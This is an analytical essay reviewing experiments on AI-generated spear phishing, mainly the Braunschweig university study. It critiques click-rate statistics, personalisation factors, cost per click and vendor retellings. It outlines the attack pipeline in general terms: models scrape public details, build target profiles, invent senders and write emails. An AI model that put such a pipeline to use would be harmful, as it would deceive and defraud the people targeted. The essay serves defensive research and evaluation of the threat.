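In 2023, IBM tested a human-written phishing email and one written by ChatGPT on about 1,600 staff. The human-written email had the higher click rate, 14% against 11%. If each email went to half the staff, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Schneier, who had earlier commented on such tests, helped run one in 2023 with the researcher Fredrik Heiding and others. The study sent 112 people ordinary phishing emails, emails written by GPT-4, emails that people had written using psychological techniques, or emails that combined the last two methods. According to Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4's emails drew click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for those that people had written using psychological techniques.

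In 2024, Heiding, Schneier and a partly new team found that fully automated phishing emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same rate as emails by human experts. They used GPT-4o to look people up online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write to them. AI emails that the researchers were free to correct drew clicks from 56% of recipients, and a reworked spam email from 12%. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the study as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*.

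This study is good evidence that AI can do the whole job unaided, which GovTech had not shown, but much weaker evidence that AI and experts are equally good. The 101 participants were split into four groups, so the 54% and 56% for the two kinds of AI email each represent 14 people. With groups that small, the true gap between AI and experts could be as large as 27 percentage points in either direction.

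Claude's emails could mention a person's latest projects and collaborators, while the experts tailored theirs only to things like where someone worked or studied. Claude may have needed the extra detail to match the experts. Because the participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", 54% is a poor guide to how often office workers would click.

Retellings have already distorted the tie between AI and human experts, much as they did the GovTech result. *Spear Phishing Trends 2026* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Adaptive Security, compares AI's 54% with 12% for "human-written messages". The 12% is the figure for the spam, and the post omits the experts' 54%. Another vendor, Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, reported in 2025 that its AI had overtaken its human red team after losing to it in 2023.

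### The test on 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues presented a study in August 2026 that had about 50 times as many participants as GovTech's. They ran the experiment with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training.

The researchers began by searching the web for each employee's email address. The search found nothing for 3,731 people, so they sent each of these people one of two generic emails, chosen at random. It found some public information about the other 4,010. From this group, the researchers randomly picked 100 to receive personalised emails written by a human and 600 to receive the generic ones. The remaining 3,310 got personalised emails written by AI.

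The human-written generic email was a password-reset notice modelled on the university's earlier training. For the AI-written one, the researchers chose an invitation to a staff survey from three drafts by GPT-4o.

The researchers generated the personalised emails with open-weight models on their own hardware, as an attacker might to avoid detection by a provider. One model extracted details about the recipient from the top five search results, and a second turned them into a profile. A third selected a suitable fictional sender, such as a conference organiser, and a fine-tuned version of that third model wrote the email. All were much smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers read every email and removed four for inappropriate content but did not polish the rest.

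The human competitor was a senior researcher who specialised in phishing and worked from the same information and invented senders. The researcher had five minutes to research each target and two to write.

| Email | Clicks, all recipients | Clicks, recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| Generic, AI | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
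| Personalised, AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Personalised, human | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |

The table is based on delivered emails. In the paper, the click rate for AI-personalised emails is 10.0% because the researchers divided the 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails they sent, though they used delivered emails for the other three headline rates. This small slip understates the AI's result.

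The two generic emails are the closest thing here to a repeat of GovTech's comparison, and they performed about equally. The human email led by 0.4 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce more than half the time. For this pair of emails, the data are hard to reconcile with an AI lead of more than about one point, whereas GPT-3 led by 3.9 points in GovTech's test. But both tests are weak because they compared only one email of each kind, and in this one the two emails were also about different things. Czybik and colleagues also cite a study of 9,129 people at another university, in which Bethany and colleagues found that AI emails could match human ones when they seemed to come from inside the organisation.

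### How much the personalisation added

In the final paper, as in the earlier version, Czybik and colleagues write that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. They also give a more exact factor of 2.74, which comes from comparing all personalised emails, including human-written ones, with all generic ones (10.8% against 3.9%). Excluding the human-written emails lowers the factor to about 2.6.

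BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, put "three times as effective" at the top of its press release, *AI Goes Phishing*, and 2.4 times in the text. It did not explain the lower number, which could come from dividing 10.0% by the 4.1% for the human generic email.

A more serious problem with all of these factors is that every personalised email went to somebody with public information, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. People with public information clicked 5.9% of the generic emails, and those without clicked 3.6%. One possible reason is that more people in the second group had abandoned their mailboxes, since a larger share of the emails sent to them never arrived.

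The 600 people whom the researchers set aside at random allow a fairer comparison, using figures from the paper's appendix. Among people with public information, AI personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%:

(330 ÷ 3,177) ÷ (32 ÷ 547) ≈ 1.8.

The uncertainty range for that factor is about 1.25 to 2.5. A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries, so the AI-personalised emails almost certainly did better, but they came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it. Compared with the AI generic email alone, the factor is only 1.5, and a gap that size would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

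The gain was also very uneven. The researchers divided people into thirds by the length of the profile the AI had written about them. In the third with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked the personalised email and 5.5% clicked a generic one, so tailoring made little difference. In the other two thirds, tailoring about doubled the click rate, from 6.0% to 12.4%.

Czybik and colleagues had expected more information about a target to make the emails more effective. But they found that models given more information paraphrased more and strayed further from the facts in the profile, which made the emails less specific. People with a large public presence clicked the generic emails about as often as everyone else, so this explanation looks more likely than the alternative that they are more careful.

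*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey, suggests another way that extra detail can backfire. Participants found AI messages more convincing when the details fitted their job and routines, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. A small model can easily get details wrong when it has to reconcile five web pages, some of them about a person with a similar name.

The university had told staff about the training a week before the first emails went out, but not exactly when to expect them. Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are therefore a lower bound, citing an earlier experiment in which people who had no warning clicked more. This is reasonable for the rates themselves but less clear for the comparison between emails, because staff had already seen password-reset notices in training. If the warning reminded them of those notices, it would have reduced clicks on the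 human generic email most and made personalisation look more effective than it was.

### People won on quality and lost on cost

The human specialist's personalised emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. With only 99 emails delivered, the specialist's true click rate was probably between 17% and 34%, still well above the AI's. This is a better comparison than the 2024 tie because the human and the AI had the same information. It also improves on GovTech's comparison in one respect, because the specialist wrote a separate email for each target, so a single bad email could not decide the result. A different specialist might still have done better or worse.

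The result shows that a skilled person could beat small models that anyone can download, but not that a person would beat the best models of 2026, which the study did not test. Czybik and colleagues describe the human emails as an "upper bound" on what more advanced models might achieve, but there is no good reason to treat one researcher's seven minutes of work as the limit. In a small side trial, they found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their own models did.

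In September 2026, researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah reported that their AI-generated messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*. KSL also reported that AI "matched or outperformed" people in 80% of cases. Like GovTech's "matched or exceeded", that wording counts ties in the AI's favor.

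According to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), the study began about three years earlier and used GPT-4, so its messages were older than the news coverage. Participants had supplied personal details for cybersecurity students to use, and they rated how convincing the messages were. The study therefore tested persuasion when good information was already available. It is weaker evidence of whether AI could have found that information, or of how busy people treat an unexpected email.

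Schneier's concern was cost, and the Braunschweig experiment provides much useful evidence on it. The AI pipeline produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or three cents each, and most of the money went to renting a graphics processor for 50 hours. The specialist needed almost 12 hours to produce 100 emails.

Suppose again that a person's time costs $20 an hour. Seven minutes then cost $2.33. The useful comparison is with generic phishing, which costs almost nothing per email and would have got 5.9% of these people to click anyway. The price of each additional click is therefore:

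- for AI, $0.03 ÷ (0.104 − 0.059) ≈ $0.67;
- for the specialist, $2.33 ÷ (0.242 − 0.059) ≈ $13.

The AI's emails were less than half as effective, but each extra click cost about a twentieth as much. These figures leave out the cost of building the software, which matters for a small campaign but hardly for a large one. They are also based on unedited emails, and GovTech's experiment had left open how well these cheaper emails would work.

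Heiding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their own economic analysis, in which AI made large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. That number deserves more caution because they used marketing data to estimate the share of people who go on to lose money, with a plausible range of 0.6% to 7.9%, and wrote that the payoff from a victim could be anywhere from $10 to more than $10,000. They argue that a different share would change the size of the profits but not which method is most profitable. Schneier co-wrote the analysis, so the Braunschweig figures are a more independent check on his prediction.

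Clicks are also only a rough measure of harm. In *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, Townsend (2026) reported on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well. In *Engineered Persuasion*, as messages became more personal, people who did not intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them. If people behave the same way at work, a tailored campaign could run for longer before the security team hears about it.

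### GovTech's place in the research

Neither of the two main research teams built on the GovTech experiment. Czybik and colleagues omit it from their references and from their table of nine earlier studies, where it would have fitted. The table records whether researchers used AI to personalise emails, tested them on a large group, and compared them with generic or personalised emails written by people. GovTech used AI to personalise emails and compared them with generic ones written by people, but tested them on a small group.

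The same table leaves out the 2024 test by Heiding and colleagues, and that omission matters more. Czybik and colleagues write that no earlier study had compared spear phishing by AI and by humans, but the 2024 test had done so with 101 people. Czybik and colleagues can still claim the first large-scale comparison.

Heiding and colleagues don't discuss GovTech in their review of earlier work, although their co-author Bruce Schneier had blogged about it in 2021. They write that earlier research lacked a thorough comparison of fully automated phishing with human experts. GovTech's experiment would not have filled that gap. It may also have been easy to miss, because the team presented it at hacker conferences and never published it in an academic journal.

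### What criminals are doing

Evidence of how attackers actually use AI is much patchier than experimental evidence of what they could do with it. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency estimated that about 13% of the phishing it analysed from 2023 showed signs of AI. That suggests phishers were regularly using AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release, but that most either didn't use it or hid it well.

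The true share could be higher or lower, because signs of AI are hard to read. In the Brigham Young study, participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a message only 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Software may do better on raw AI text, but GovTech's own detection test was discouraging. Ordinary filters may not notice such emails at all. When Czybik and colleagues exposed the university's commercial spam filter and security system to 3,949 of their emails, it flagged one. (For the experiment itself, they had the filter let everything through.)

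Individual cases provide firmer evidence. In 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that at least one organised group had been using for phishing with ChatGPT, though one case is weak evidence of how common this is.

Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures that show a steep rise in phishing between 2019 and 2023. ChatGPT came out only near the end of that period, so these crime totals are very weak evidence of AI's effect on phishing.
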